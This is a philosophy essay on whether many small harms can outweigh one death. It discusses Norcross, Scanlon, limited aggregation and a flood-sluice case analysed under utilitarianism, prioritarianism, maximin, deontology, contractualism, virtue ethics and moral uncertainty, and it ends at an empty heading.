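Scanlon thought we must be able to justify what we do to each person affected, individually. If we left Jones to suffer so that the match could stay on air, we could justify it to him only by pointing to individual viewers who would otherwise have missed part of it. No viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his, and nobody experiences the viewers' combined disappointment. Nozick made a similar point about the separateness of persons. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) says it may have been a mistake to develop a specific moral theory from the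 idea of justifying our actions to others, but people can agree with him about Jones without accepting the theory.

Comparing people one at a time is harder to defend when the smaller losses are still serious. If the crew could save either Jones, the trapped worker, or a thousand people who would each lose the use of their legs, none of the thousand would have as strong a complaint as Jones, so the crew would have to save him. Even many people who side with Jones reject that conclusion.

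### Headaches and speed limits

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) defends the view that Scanlon's example is supposed to refute. He argues that consequentialists should accept what he calls "life for headaches", the claim that it is permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent a large enough finite number of mild, hour-long headaches.

To make this less shocking, Norcross compares it with most people's belief that the United States has no duty to impose a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour. Such a limit would very probably save many lives a year, and the main benefit of higher limits is convenience. Some people respond that he has convinced them to support the limit. He answers that the same argument applies to limits of 40 and 30, and then to abolishing private cars, which few people would support.

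Norcross considers eight differences between killing one person to cure many headaches and allowing a high speed limit that leads to more road deaths. He thinks none of them matters enough to separate the two cases. One difference is that nobody knows who the extra road deaths will be. Norcross imagines a governor who wants to kill the few survivors of a disaster in New York. Bombing the city without finding out who they are would be no better than writing down their names and shooting them. Another difference is that a high speed limit only lets people die, whereas the headache case involves killing. Norcross replies with the example of Fred, who is running for a train with the only cure for a town's headaches when he passes a drowning baby. Fred would kill nobody by running on, but most of us are as sure that he must stop as we are that killing someone to cure headaches is wrong.

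A better objection is that drivers mostly trade a small risk to themselves for their own convenience. Each trade then happens within one life, like a painful visit to the dentist, and nobody has to add up losses across people. Norcross replies that the victims include children who had no say and people killed by exhaust fumes who may never go near a car. He also says we would be no happier about killing someone to cure headaches if she were one of the sufferers and we relieved her headache first. This second reply is weak, because she would face certain death rather than a small risk.

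Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, makes a fairer comparison. He thinks most of us accept two claims:

1. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
2. It is better for five million people each to run that risk than for each of them to have a moderate headache for 24 hours.

Suppose five million people could each either have a headache or take a one-in-a-million risk of death. It is plausible that one death is better than everyone taking the risk, because the risks would cause five deaths on average, and the chance that nobody would die is under 1%. It is also plausible that everyone taking the risk is better than everyone having a headache, because people often take risks of about that size for small benefits. If both claims are true and "better than" is transitive, one death is better than five million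 headaches.

### From a death to a headache in nine steps

Norcross's earlier paper also contains a *spectrum argument*, which doesn't depend on risk. It starts with a death and moves through a series of harms, each milder than the last but suffered by many more people. Norcross doesn't specify the numbers. In the version below, the number of victims grows tenfold at each step, reaching 10ᵏ after *k* steps.

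| Step | Harm to each person | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Death | 1 |
| 1 | Paralysis from the neck down | 10 |
| 2 | Paralysis of both legs | 100 |
| 3 | Loss of a leg | 1,000 |
| 4 | Loss of a foot | 10,000 |
| 5 | Badly broken leg | 100,000 |
| 6 | Broken ankle | 1 million |
| 7 | Sprained ankle | 10 million |
| 8 | Broken window | 100 million |
| 9 | Mild headache for an hour | 1 billion |

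Each row seems worse than the one above it. Ten million sprained ankles, for example, seem worse than a million broken ones. If every row is worse than the one above it, and "worse than" is transitive, then 100 million broken windows are worse than a death, and so are a billion mild headaches.

A reader who finds some of these steps too big can use smaller ones. With fifty steps that each increase the number of people by 50%, the last group would have about 640 million people.

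Anyone who puts the trapped worker ahead of any number of windows has to reject part of this argument. She could say that one of the steps is false, and that some harm is worse than any number of slightly milder ones. Death is the natural place for such a break, but then, as Norcross points out, one death would be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. A break further down, say between losing a foot and badly breaking a leg, is even harder to believe. Putting a ceiling on the total badness of minor losses also implies a break somewhere. Someone who refuses to add up different people's losses at all rejects every step, so she would save one person from death rather than even ten thousand from paralysis.

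Temkin accepts that each step makes things worse but rejects transitivity. He discusses a similar sequence of pains that get milder and longer within one very long life, starting with two years of torture and ending with a hangnail. He suggests that the torture might score 7 for badness, while a hangnail could never score more than 1 however long it lasted. Norcross replies that these scores can't be right if every step makes things worse, because the score would then have to rise each time and couldn't go from 7 to 1 or less.

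Giving up transitivity can also leave an agent with no permissible option. Norcross imagines a trolley driver with three buttons. One leads to a single death, another to a million broken legs, and the third to ten billion mild headaches. If he presses none of them, all three happen. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then whichever button he presses, another would have been better.

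Another response is that a death and a huge number of headaches can't be compared, but that wouldn't mean the crew must save the worker. The crew may do either job if an act is permissible whenever no alternative is better, but neither if a permissible act has to be at least as good as every alternative.

Norcross accepts the conclusion, which implies that the crew should sometimes let the worker die to save windows. His defenders could say that we can't trust our reactions to numbers like a billion, which nobody can picture. That reply is less convincing for the crew, because 7.1 million houses, a large but imaginable number, would be enough to outweigh the worker's death even at a hundred times the official value of a death.

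### Counting only losses that are close enough

Frances Kamm proposed in 1993 that some losses are too small to count when someone else has much more at stake. Scanlon took a similar position in his book. According to this view, called *limited aggregation*, a large number of lesser harms can outweigh a death, but only if each is serious enough to be *relevant* to it. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, developed the idea into a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims, which works roughly like this:

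1. Everyone who stands to gain has a claim to help. Her claim is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be.
2. Compare each claim with the strongest claim that competes with it, and ignore any that is too weak by comparison.
3. Add up the remaining claims, giving stronger ones more weight, and choose the option that satisfies the largest total.

So the rule has a screening step, but it screens people's claims and not the agent's options.

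Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, explains how to tell when a claim is too weak. He considers a person who can prevent either her own loss or a stranger's, and who cares about herself as much as morality allows. If she may put herself first, her claim is relevant. Voorhoeve thinks she may use her own resources to save herself from paraplegia, even if the stranger dies as a result, but may not let him die to spare herself a headache.

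A householder may not let the worker die to save his own window, so the windows are irrelevant, and the crew should free the worker however many houses there are.

Broken legs are harder to judge. Most of us would probably say that a person may not let a stranger die to avoid a clean break that heals in three months. If so, no number of such breaks could outweigh the worker's life. If the break would leave her with a permanent limp, perhaps she may let the stranger die, and then enough breaks of that kind could outweigh a death. Broken windows wouldn't count against a broken leg of either kind, since nobody may let a stranger's leg break to save $200.

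In real cases, many small losses can bring some serious ones. If seven million windows broke, some people would cut themselves badly on the glass, and their claims might be relevant. Daniel Hausman objected that limited aggregation implies every public health system is wrong to treat minor ailments. Voorhoeve similarly replies that a cold occasionally turns into a dangerous lung infection, so treating colds can save lives. Voorhoeve also mentions Oregon, where in 1990 officials recommended putting tooth capping ahead of treatment for appendicitis because it was more cost-effective. The public was outraged, as limited aggregation would lead us to expect.

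Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people that asked whether preventing enough cases of paraplegia, or enough headaches, could take priority over saving a young adult's life. About 64% said yes for paraplegia and no for headaches, as his rule implies. Another 31% said no to both, and 4% said yes to both, as someone who always adds up losses would. But most of the people asked were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and people interested in the question were probably more likely to answer.

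### When adding a group changes the choice

Voorhoeve's rule can make an agent's choice depend on an option that she won't take. In his example, she can save one person from death, 1,000 people from paraplegia, or a billion people from losing a finger. Suppose that losing a finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death, and that each group outweighs the one before it whenever its claims are relevant. If the agent can help only one of the last two groups, she should save the fingers. If she can also save the dying person, the fingers no longer count, and she should prevent the paraplegia.

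Critics, including Norcross and Derek Parfit, find this absurd. The agent lets the person die either way, yet she has to find out whether she could have saved him.

The rule therefore breaks contraction consistency, so screening is risky even when it removes only options the agent wouldn't choose. If she dropped the option of saving the dying person because she knew she wouldn't take it, she would save the fingers rather than prevent the paraplegias, which is wrong under the rule when all the options are considered.

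Voorhoeve replies that ordinary morality works the same way. Suppose you have a spare room and decide not to take in an asylum seeker, as you are entitled to do. Then a friend asks to stay for a few months, as you once promised he could. You may turn him away to take in the asylum seeker, but not just because you like living alone. So his request changes what you may do even if you won't grant it. Similarly, Voorhoeve thinks that letting someone die to save other people's fingers is disrespectful to him, but letting him die to prevent a thousand paraplegias is not.

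The reply shows that such a pattern can make sense, but Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve fails to solve the problems that come from requiring people to make cyclical choices. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, finds the replies on this point convincing but raises a different problem, which arises when one group contains people with both strong and weak claims.

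In Tomlin's example, a lifeboat is on its way to save 100 people from a mild impairment, because together their claims outweigh those of ten people elsewhere who face a severe one. The crew then learns that one of the 100 is dying. If we judge every claim against the strongest claim anywhere, the mild impairments no longer count, because they are too minor compared with a death. That leaves only the dying person's claim against the ten severe impairments, which outweigh a death in this example. So the boat must turn round to save the ten, even though it would have saved the dying person if he had faced only a mild impairment.

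We could instead compare each claim only with the competing claims in the other group. The lifeboat then keeps going, but Tomlin has another example. Suppose ten people facing severe impairment only just outweigh one dying person. Then one person with a mild impairment joins the dying person's side, and a billion such people join the other. Her claim counts because the strongest claim against it is a severe impairment, while the billion claims don't count because they compete with a death. So her claim can tip the balance, and the agent must abandon the ten and the billion to save two people. Mann defends this way of comparing claims against Tomlin's objections in *The relevance view*, and takes the defence further in a doctoral thesis (2026).

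Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, considers a related problem from Joe Horton. It assumes that four lost limbs are as bad as one death, four lost fingers are as bad as one case of paraplegia, and lost fingers are irrelevant when weighed against a death.

| The agent can prevent | Limited aggregation says to prevent |
|---|---|
| 1 death or 5 lost limbs | The lost limbs |
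| 100 paraplegias or 1,000 lost fingers | The lost fingers |
| 1 death or 1,000 lost fingers | The death |
| 100 paraplegias or 5 lost limbs | The paraplegias |

Suppose that the dying person and the 100 people facing paraplegia are in one hospital ward, those losing limbs and fingers are in another, and the agent has the resources to help only one ward. Her separate choices in the first two rows favor helping the second ward, and those in the last two favor helping the first, so she goes against two of them whichever ward she helps. Hart concludes that every form of limited aggregation leads to such conflicts.

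He thinks it's tolerable, because the value of a combination isn't always the sum of its parts. A football team can have the better player in every position and still lose to a team that plays well together. Patients in a ward don't affect one another the way footballers do, but supporters of limited aggregation already believe that one person's claim can affect whether another's counts, so they can accept the comparison.

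Hart would help the first ward, but he rejects any view on which a group can lose by gaining more claims than its rival gains, when its new claims are at least as strong as the rival's. That seems to rule out the version in which one extra person outweighs a billion.

### Limited aggregation under risk

*A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk, 2024) describes a captain with a supply of medicine and three islands that need it. Without it, one person on island A will die, 1,000 people on B will each lose an arm, and a million people on C will each lose a finger. Limited aggregation could favour B over A and C over B, but A over C because losing a finger is irrelevant when compared with a death.

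There is thick fog, and the captain knows only that she can reach two of the islands, one nearer than the other. There are three equally likely possibilities:

| Nearer island | Farther island | Limited aggregation says to sail to |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | B, the farther |
| B | C | C, the farther |
| C | A | A, the farther |

It seems she should sail to the farther island, since that would be right in every case. But each islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue whichever island she sails to, and the people on the farther island have a stressful wait. So sailing to the nearer island gives every islander better prospects, and they would all vote for it.

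Kowalczyk shows that a supporter of limited aggregation can favour either island. On an *ex ante* version, the captain compares people's prospects before anyone knows what will happen, and should go to the nearer island. On an *ex post* version, she considers the harms people would suffer in each possible case, ignores the irrelevant ones, and averages the totals across cases, and should go to the farther island.

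The two versions also differ on Norcross's argument about five million people. On the ex ante version, a one-in-a-million risk of death is a small enough burden that a day's headache can count against it, so people may run the risk to avoid the headache. But each such risk is irrelevant when compared with a certain death, so the agent should save one person who is sure to die rather than remove the risk from all five million, even though five of them will die on average. This version therefore implies that Norcross's first claim is false.

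On the ex post version, the agent should remove the risk, which saves five lives on average. If five million people run the risk, someone will almost certainly die, so their headaches hardly count against removing it. She should therefore let all five million have headaches, even if every one of them would rather take the risk.

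## How moral theories rank the same actions

A moral theory has to combine answers to several disputed questions: whether to bar killing, whether to add up small losses, and how far to favour the people with most to lose. Two theories can give the same verdict on a case for different reasons, so it helps to apply all the theories to one case and then change its details.

A river is rising, and a keeper controls a sluice above a town. If she keeps it shut, the flood will destroy 200 homes. Their owners have all left, but none of them has insurance. If she opens it, the water will run across the fields and the homes will survive, but a man in a hut will drown. She can't reach him in time.

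Suppose that everyone involved has 40 units of well-being ahead of them, that death removes all 40, that losing a home removes 0.3, and that each home has one owner. These numbers are invented but not outlandish. With them, one death is as bad as the loss of about 133 homes. If a death is valued at $14.2 million, the figure the US Department of Transportation uses, each lost home is valued at about $106,500.

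### Utilitarianism

A utilitarian picks the option with the most total well-being. Keeping the sluice shut loses 200 × 0.3 = 60 units and opening it loses 40, so she opens it.

The best argument for this way of choosing may be a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he derived a form of utilitarianism for a fixed population from little more than three premises: expected utility theory, impartiality, and the principle that an option is better overall if it gives each person better prospects.

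Before the flood, each of the 201 people is equally likely to end up in the hut. If the keeper opens the sluice, each has a 1 in 201 chance of losing 40 units, an average loss of 0.20. If she keeps it shut, each has a 200 in 201 chance of losing 0.3 units, an average loss of 0.30. Opening the sluice gives everyone better prospects, and impartiality implies that it can't matter which of them turns out to be the man in the hut.

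According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, the theorem supports utilitarianism only with further premises. One of these, called Bernoulli, amounts to the claim that a gamble is exactly as good for a person as the average well-being it offers. If we replace Bernoulli with a different premise, such as that a gamble with a small chance of losing everything is worse for a person than its average well-being, the same reasoning leads to prioritarianism.

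Utilitarianism also has implications that few people accept. With only 134 homes at stake, the keeper should still drown the man, for a net gain of 0.2 units, less than the value of one home. In another case, the hut is empty, but the gate has jammed and she can open it only by going into the water, where she will drown. Her death would be a loss of 40 units, but it would save 60, so a utilitarian must say that she is obliged to die for other people's houses. We might admire a keeper who did that, but hardly anyone would say she had to.

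### Prioritarianism

Prioritarians hold that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off the person who gets it is. Adler, in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, states the difference formally. Utilitarians add up people's well-being, while prioritarians first put each person's number through a function that always rises but gets flatter. The square root is a simple example. In the sluice case,

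loss from keeping it shut = 200 × (√40 − √39.7) ≈ 4.75

loss from opening it = √40 − √0 ≈ 6.32

so a prioritarian who uses square roots keeps it shut. The homeowners lose a little well-being from near the top of the curve, where it is flat. The man in the hut loses everything, including the units at the bottom that matter most. She would open the sluice for 267 homes, twice as many as a utilitarian needs. With logarithms in place of square roots she would never open it, because a logarithm falls without limit as well-being approaches zero.

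The prioritarian's answer also depends on whether she counts past well-being. Adler's framework measures each person's lifetime well-being, and the 40 units cover only the future. If everyone has already enjoyed another 40, opening the sluice lowers the man from 80 to 40, while keeping it shut lowers each homeowner from 80 to 79.7. The total loss in prioritarian value is then about 2.62 for opening it and 3.36 for keeping it shut, so the prioritarian opens it. A utilitarian can ignore past well-being because it adds the same amount to both totals.

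Prioritarianism is attractive because it explains why we should help the worse off without treating equality as good in itself. If a flood ruins the rich and helps nobody, a prioritarian can call it purely a loss, while someone who values equality for its own sake has to admit that the flood does some good because it reduces inequality.

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve published the best-known objection to prioritarianism in 2009. *Prioritarianism* (Agmon and Hitchens, 2019) illustrates it with two siblings, one disabled and one able-bodied, who must live in the same place. A stranger has to choose whether they live in the city, which has medical support, or in the country.

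| | Disabled child | Able-bodied child |
|---|---|---|
| City | 40 | 50 |
| Country | 20 | 90 |

The country has the higher total, 110 against 90. A prioritarian chooses the city if she gives enough extra weight to the worse off. If she adds up square roots, the country still scores higher (13.96 against 13.40), but if she adds up logarithms, the city does (7.60 against 7.50).

Suppose there is only one child, who has an even chance of being disabled or able-bodied. The numbers are the same, so the prioritarian has just as strong a reason to choose the city. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think that is a mistake. If the stranger chose the country and the child turned out disabled, she could explain that she was maximizing that child's own expected welfare. With two children, she could tell the disabled sibling only that she had made someone better off than him even better off.

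Agmon and Hitchens reply that a prioritarian can also value autonomy, which gives her a reason to choose for a single child as that child would choose for herself, but no such reason when two children's interests conflict. Otsuka and Voorhoeve had tried to block this reply by stipulating that the child is too young to have informed preferences. But Agmon and Hitchens argue that the stranger could then measure welfare only by a list of things that are good for anyone, whatever they want or enjoy, and many prioritarians reject such lists. *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) gives the simpler answer that neglecting the unity of one person's life wouldn't straightforwardly count against a view about distributing things between people. That seems right, and it doesn't change the verdict on the sluice. Other critics go further, such as David McCarthy, who thinks the priority view fails on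 both ethical and conceptual grounds.

### Maximin

Agmon and Hitchens describe utilitarianism as the limit of prioritarianism where the worse off get no extra weight, and something like *maximin* as the limit where they get infinite weight. A keeper who follows maximin picks the option whose worst-off person is best off. The worst-off person ends up at 0 if she opens the sluice and at 39.7 if she doesn't, so she keeps it shut, however many homes there are.

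John Rawls made the principle famous. He argued that people choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in it, would protect themselves against the worst position. The principle is appealing because nobody at the bottom has to give something up so that people above can have more.

Harsanyi's 1975 critique of Rawls, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argues that the principle leads to absurd decisions. The sluice case gives an example if we change it so that opening the sluice would only spoil the man's crops, a loss of 0.4 units. The worst-off person would then be at 39.6 with the sluice open and 39.7 with it shut, so maximin requires the keeper to let the town flood, even if it had a million homes.

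Applying maximin to the sluice gate is a little unfair to Rawls, who proposed it for a different question. According to *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, he asked which principles should govern how the basic structure of society distributes *primary goods*, things like rights and income that people need whatever their plans are. Harsanyi instead had everyone behind the veil assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximize expected utility, as in the calculation for the 201 people. Lara Buchak keeps the equal chances but makes the people choosing reasonably cautious about risk, and their degree of caution determines how much priority the worse off get.

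### Deontology and contractualism

A keeper who accepts an absolute ban on killing doesn't compare 40 with 60. She rules out opening the sluice because it would kill the man, so she must keep it shut. Many deontologists accept something less strict, such as a rule that sometimes permits people to redirect a threat or cause death as a side effect. Opening the sluice would do both. But people who accept such exceptions usually require the good achieved to be proportionate to the death, and few would think that saving houses meets that requirement.

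In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David McNaughton and Piers Rawling (2011) point out that common sense recognises special obligations, constraints and permissions, so a deontology with all three is closer to it than simple consequentialism. Some consequentialists answer that common sense is wrong and needs reform. But it's hard to argue about morality without using intuitions about cases as evidence, and the intuition that one may not drown a man to save houses is among the firmest. The ban on drowning him looks much worse if two people are asleep in the town, because the keeper must still keep the sluice shut and two people die instead of one.

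*Contractualists* reach the same verdict on the original case by comparing complaints. On Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. The man in the hut could reasonably reject a principle that let the keeper drown him, because he stands to lose 40 units and no homeowner more than 0.3. The view is appealing because, as with Jones in the transmitter room, the keeper can justify her choice to each person individually.

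Risk is a problem for contractualism, as it is for limited aggregation. Since each of us accepts tiny risks of death for convenience, it seems nobody could reasonably reject a rule that lets everyone drive. Yet under that rule a few people will die so that many others can save a little time, and contractualists object to such trades. Those who judge a rule by each person's prospects in advance can accept driving, but they might also have to accept a standing order to open the sluice, as long as the town adopted it before anyone knew who would be in the hut. Contractualists can reject the order if they instead judge rules by what finally happens to people, but then it is hard to defend letting everyone drive.

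Sven Ove Hansson suggested in 2003 that we may expose a person to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Such a system might cover a townsman who happened to be sheltering in the hut, but it wouldn't cover a shepherd who lives there and has no house in the town.

Theories that rank the actions the same way in the original case can rank them differently in variations of it. In the third column below, the sluice is already open, and the keeper can close it to save the man, but the 200 homes would then be lost.

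| Theory | 200 homes | 300 homes | Sluice already open | Two people will also drown if it stays shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Open | Open | Leave it open | Open |
| Prioritarianism (square roots) | Keep shut | Open | Close it | Open |
| Maximin | Keep shut | Keep shut | Close it | Tie |
| Ban on killing | Keep shut | Keep shut | Either | Keep shut |
| Contractualism | Keep shut | Keep shut | Close it | Disputed |

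When the sluice is already open, leaving it alone doesn't count as killing for a deontologist, so a keeper who follows only the ban on killing is permitted to let the man drown. She is required to save him only if she also has a duty to rescue people. In the last column, maximin gives a tie because somebody ends up at zero either way. This case is hard for contractualists because each of the three people has an equally strong complaint, and contractualists disagree about whether the number of people on each side should then decide.

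### Virtue ethics

Virtue ethicists ask what a just, kind and sensible person would do in the keeper's place, rather than starting with the two options. The answer may include things that aren't counted in any total of outcomes. Such a person would look for a way to warn the man before she touched the gate. If she had to flood the town, she wouldn't do it casually, and she would probably help people dig out the next morning. Most of us judge a keeper partly by such things, which the other theories barely cover.

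The approach may not produce a ranking. Kindness to 200 families favors one option and justice to one man favors the other, and there is no common measure for comparing the two. Two admirable keepers could disagree, or a wise person could find both options terrible and decline to call either better. A keeper who isn't especially wise also can't tell what a wise person would do by imagining one.

Philippa Foot thought that talk of the best outcome was confused. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, she argued that we can understand "the best outcome" only as the one that benevolence favours among the actions that justice permits. On that view, the keeper first asks whether drowning the man would be unjust. If it would, the keeper doesn't consider the benefit to the homeowners, because a benevolent person doesn't rank unjust acts. Justice rules out some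 actions, and benevolence ranks the rest. This works well when it is clear what justice permits, but gives little help in the case with two people asleep in the town.

### Rewriting a constraint as a cost

Because an outcome can include the act itself, we can turn the ban into a ranking of outcomes, even though someone who believes in the ban seems to reason quite differently from a utilitarian. Philosophers call this *consequentializing*. We rank the outcome of every act that the original theory permits above the outcome of every alternative that it forbids. If the theory also specifies how much morally better some acts are than others, we copy those amounts too.

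For the keeper, we can add a cost *K* to any outcome in which she kills someone:

value of opening = −40 − *K*

value of keeping it shut = −60

She keeps the sluice shut if *K* is above 20. With more homes at stake, *K* has to be larger, and to match an absolute ban it has to be infinite or have lexical priority. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* uses the example of a ban on lying, which becomes roughly the claim that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. This brings back the problems that infinite values cause under risk.

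The words "her own" are needed for the same reason that a heavy weight against killing had to apply only to the agent's own killings. If Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own, most people think he should still keep it. So the consequentializer makes the ranking relative to the agent. Abe should rank the outcome in which he keeps his promise above the one in which Bert and Carl keep theirs, because he has a special responsibility for his own actions.

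Consequentializers can handle permissions too, by using two rankings. On a theory named after Samuel Scheffler, an act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both. One ranking counts only other people's well-being, and the other counts everyone's but multiplies the agent's own by ten. For the keeper who could free the jammed gate only by drowning, going into the water is best on the first ranking, because her death doesn't count and would save 60 units. Staying out is best on the second, because her death counts as a loss of 400. Neither option ranks lower on both, so she may do either. This fits what most people think, although the number ten is arbitrary, according to the encyclopedia entry.

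Philosophers have different reasons for rewriting moral theories in consequentialist form. Some find the idea of judging acts by their outcomes deeply compelling and want to keep it while avoiding utilitarianism's worst verdicts. Jamie Dreier thinks a theory and its rewritten version differ no more than 100 degrees Celsius differs from 212 degrees Fahrenheit, and concludes that we should stop caring whether a theory is consequentialist. Seth Lazar calls his interest in the project "purely instrumental", because rewriting a constraint lets him use decision theory to work out what a deontologist should do when she isn't sure what will happen.

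Lazar's use of consequentializing is the easiest to defend, since he doesn't claim that the rewritten theory gives the true reasons. More generally, consequentializing shows that we can't tell from a person's choices whether she is a consequentialist, but not that everyone is one. Similarly, we could rewrite utilitarianism as a Kantian theory by stipulating that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximizes happiness, but that wouldn't make Bentham a Kantian.

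Critics deny that every moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts. Campbell Brown points to theories that allow dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong. A consistent ranking of finitely many outcomes always has at least one at the top, and the act that produces it is permissible, so the ranking can't reproduce a dilemma. Dreier replies that theories with real dilemmas are implausible. Martin Peterson would let the ranking be circular, so that every outcome has another above it, but it is then unclear whether it still counts as a ranking.

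Nozick thought this move gimmicky, and it is if the only reason for the cost *K* is to get the right answer. Abe's responsibility for his own conduct is at least an independent reason for it. But Schroeder (2006), in *Not So Promising After All*, argues that making value relative to the agent gives up the idea the project was meant to save, that it can't be wrong to bring about the best outcome. Many people find that idea compelling, but far fewer have any prior opinion about what is best-relative-to-Abe. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* tries to avoid the problem by holding that all moral theories, consequentialist or not, get their constraints by assessing states of affairs in the first person, roughly as "I kill someone" and not as "the keeper kills someone". The paper argues that even a consequentialism with the same values for everyone can then include constraints.

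The most important objection concerns explanation. W. D. Ross held in 1939 that if broken promises are bad, this is only because it is wrong to break them, so a theory that derives the wrongness from the badness reverses the order of explanation. Christopher Howard (2021) argues that the reason the keeper shouldn't drown the man is what she owes *him*, whereas on the rewritten theory she seems to refrain because she ought to prefer a world in which she herself does not kill.

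Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, replies by building the Kantian idea into the ranking. On his view, the keeper must respect the man, so she has a duty to prefer outcomes in which she doesn't mistreat him, and that preference explains why opening the sluice is wrong. He thinks constraints fit better into this framework than as separate limits on what we may do. The reply deals with the charge of self-indulgence, but a Kantian could fairly object that respect for the man already explains why the act is wrong, so the keeper doesn't need the ranking of outcomes.

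### Acting on more than one theory

Few people are certain of any of these theories. Suppose the keeper is 60% confident in utilitarianism and 40% confident in the ban on killing. She is sure of the facts about the water, the homes and the hut, but unsure which theory is correct.

Theologians argued about such cases in the seventeenth century. Jansenists held that people should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Some Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. The Jesuit rule permits the keeper to open the sluice. The Jansenist rule forbids both options, because keeping the sluice shut has a 60% chance of being wrong and opening it has a 40% chance.

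The simplest modern proposal, *My Favourite Theory*, is to act on the theory you find most likely and ignore the rest. Under this rule, the keeper opens the sluice. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the rule in 2014, but its verdicts depend on how we count theories. Suppose the keeper has 34% confidence in utilitarianism, 33% in prioritarianism with square roots and 33% in the ban. Utilitarianism is still her favourite, so she opens the sluice, although she is 66% confident that this is wrong. If we counted every slightly different priority weighting as its own theory, she might have less than 1% confidence in her favourite. Gustafsson gave the rule up in 2022 because following it can lead to a series of choices that is worse in expectation than some alternative on *every* theory the agent takes seriously.

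She could choose whichever act is most likely to be right, which means keeping the sluice shut in the three-theory case and opening it in the original one. But neither rule accounts for how much is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has 49% confidence that certain animals matter morally and can benefit a human very slightly by massively harming those animals. Under both rules, this person should harm the animals, which seems reckless.

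To take the stakes into account, many philosophers would have her *maximize expected choiceworthiness*. The choiceworthiness of an act on a theory is how strong the reasons for doing it are if that theory is true, and she averages over theories just as she would average over states of the world. If utilitarianism is true, opening the sluice is better by 60 − 40 = 20 units. Let *W* be how much worse opening is than keeping it shut if the ban is true. Then

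expected advantage of opening = 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × *W* = 12 − 0.4*W*

She should keep the sluice shut if *W* is more than 30, even though she thinks the ban is probably false.

### Is there a common unit?

The calculation requires a value for *W* in units of well-being, and the ban doesn't provide one. A utilitarian can say how much worse one act is than another, but a Kantian says only whether an act violates a duty, not whether murder is ten times as wrong as lying. Even if both theories assigned numbers to wrongness, it is hard to see what would make 30 units of one equal to 30 of the other, given that at least one of the theories is false. Edward Gracely and Brian Hedden have concluded that such comparisons are impossible.

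One proposal is to use *common ground*, the things whose value two theories may agree on, as a shared measure. Suppose the keeper's second theory is a moderate one. It agrees with the utilitarian that losing a home is as bad as losing 0.3 units, but it permits killing the man only when that saves at least 1,000 homes. On that theory, killing him is as bad as losing 300 units. In the original case, killing him would save 60 units, so *W* is 240 and she should keep the sluice shut. The method works well for moderate theories but not for absolutist ones, because on those no number of homes makes the killing permissible, which leaves us no way to measure how bad it is.

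Another proposal is that there is a single *universal scale* of moral choiceworthiness, and that each theory is an attempt to place acts on it. The keeper's doubt between theories is then doubt about how bad opening the sluice is. That would make the comparison meaningful, but she still wouldn't know what *W* is. It also implies that two theories could rank every possible act identically and still conflict, because one places acts further apart on the scale. It's unclear what evidence could support one over the other.

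The last group of proposals gives theories equal influence and derives the units from that. Ted Lockhart suggested in 2000 that in any choice, the gap between the best and worst options should be the same size under every theory. When there are only two options, only the theories' probabilities affect how much weight each gets, so the keeper always follows the more probable one. *W* is then 20, and she opens the sluice.

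Now add an option that nobody would take. The keeper could blow up the dam, which would save the homes but drown ten people.

| Option | Utilitarian value | Value under the ban, two options | Value under the ban, three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the sluice | −40 | −20 | −360 |
| Keep it shut | −60 | 0 | 0 |
| Blow up the dam | −400 | Not available | −360 |

The utilitarian gap has grown from 20 to 360, so the gap under the ban must also grow to 360. With two options, opening the sluice scores 0.6 × (−40) + 0.4 × (−20) = −32 and keeping it shut scores −36. With three, opening scores −168 and keeping it shut still scores −36. Adding dynamite as an option therefore makes keeping the sluice shut the higher-scoring choice. Andrew Sepielli showed that this kind of shift can lead an agent to make a series of choices that is wrong according to every theory she believes in.

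We could give every moral theory the same gap in value between its best and worst acts, measured once over all possible acts. But utilitarianism has no best or worst possible act, because there could always be more happy or miserable people. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord (2020) propose equalizing the *variance* instead, which measures how widely a theory's values spread around their average. This handles more cases, because some unbounded theories have a finite variance. It still requires a way to weight the infinitely many possible acts, and no weighting stands out as the correct one.

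Some moral theories only rank options, without specifying how much better one is than another. To combine such theories, several philosophers treat each theory's ranking as a ballot, weight it by the theory's probability, and use a voting rule to pick the winner. With only two theories, this doesn't help the keeper, because the more probable theory always has the majority.

Whichever scale she adopts, the theory with the highest stakes tends to determine what she should do. If *W* is a million, she should keep the sluice shut as soon as her confidence in the ban exceeds about 1 in 50,000. If killing is infinitely wrong, any confidence above zero is enough, and the same is true of any other theory on which something is infinitely wrong, however eccentric the theory. She could ignore theories below some level of confidence, but she would then have to say how finely to divide theories, just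 as people who ignore small risks have to say how finely to divide outcomes.

### Should moral doubt matter at all?

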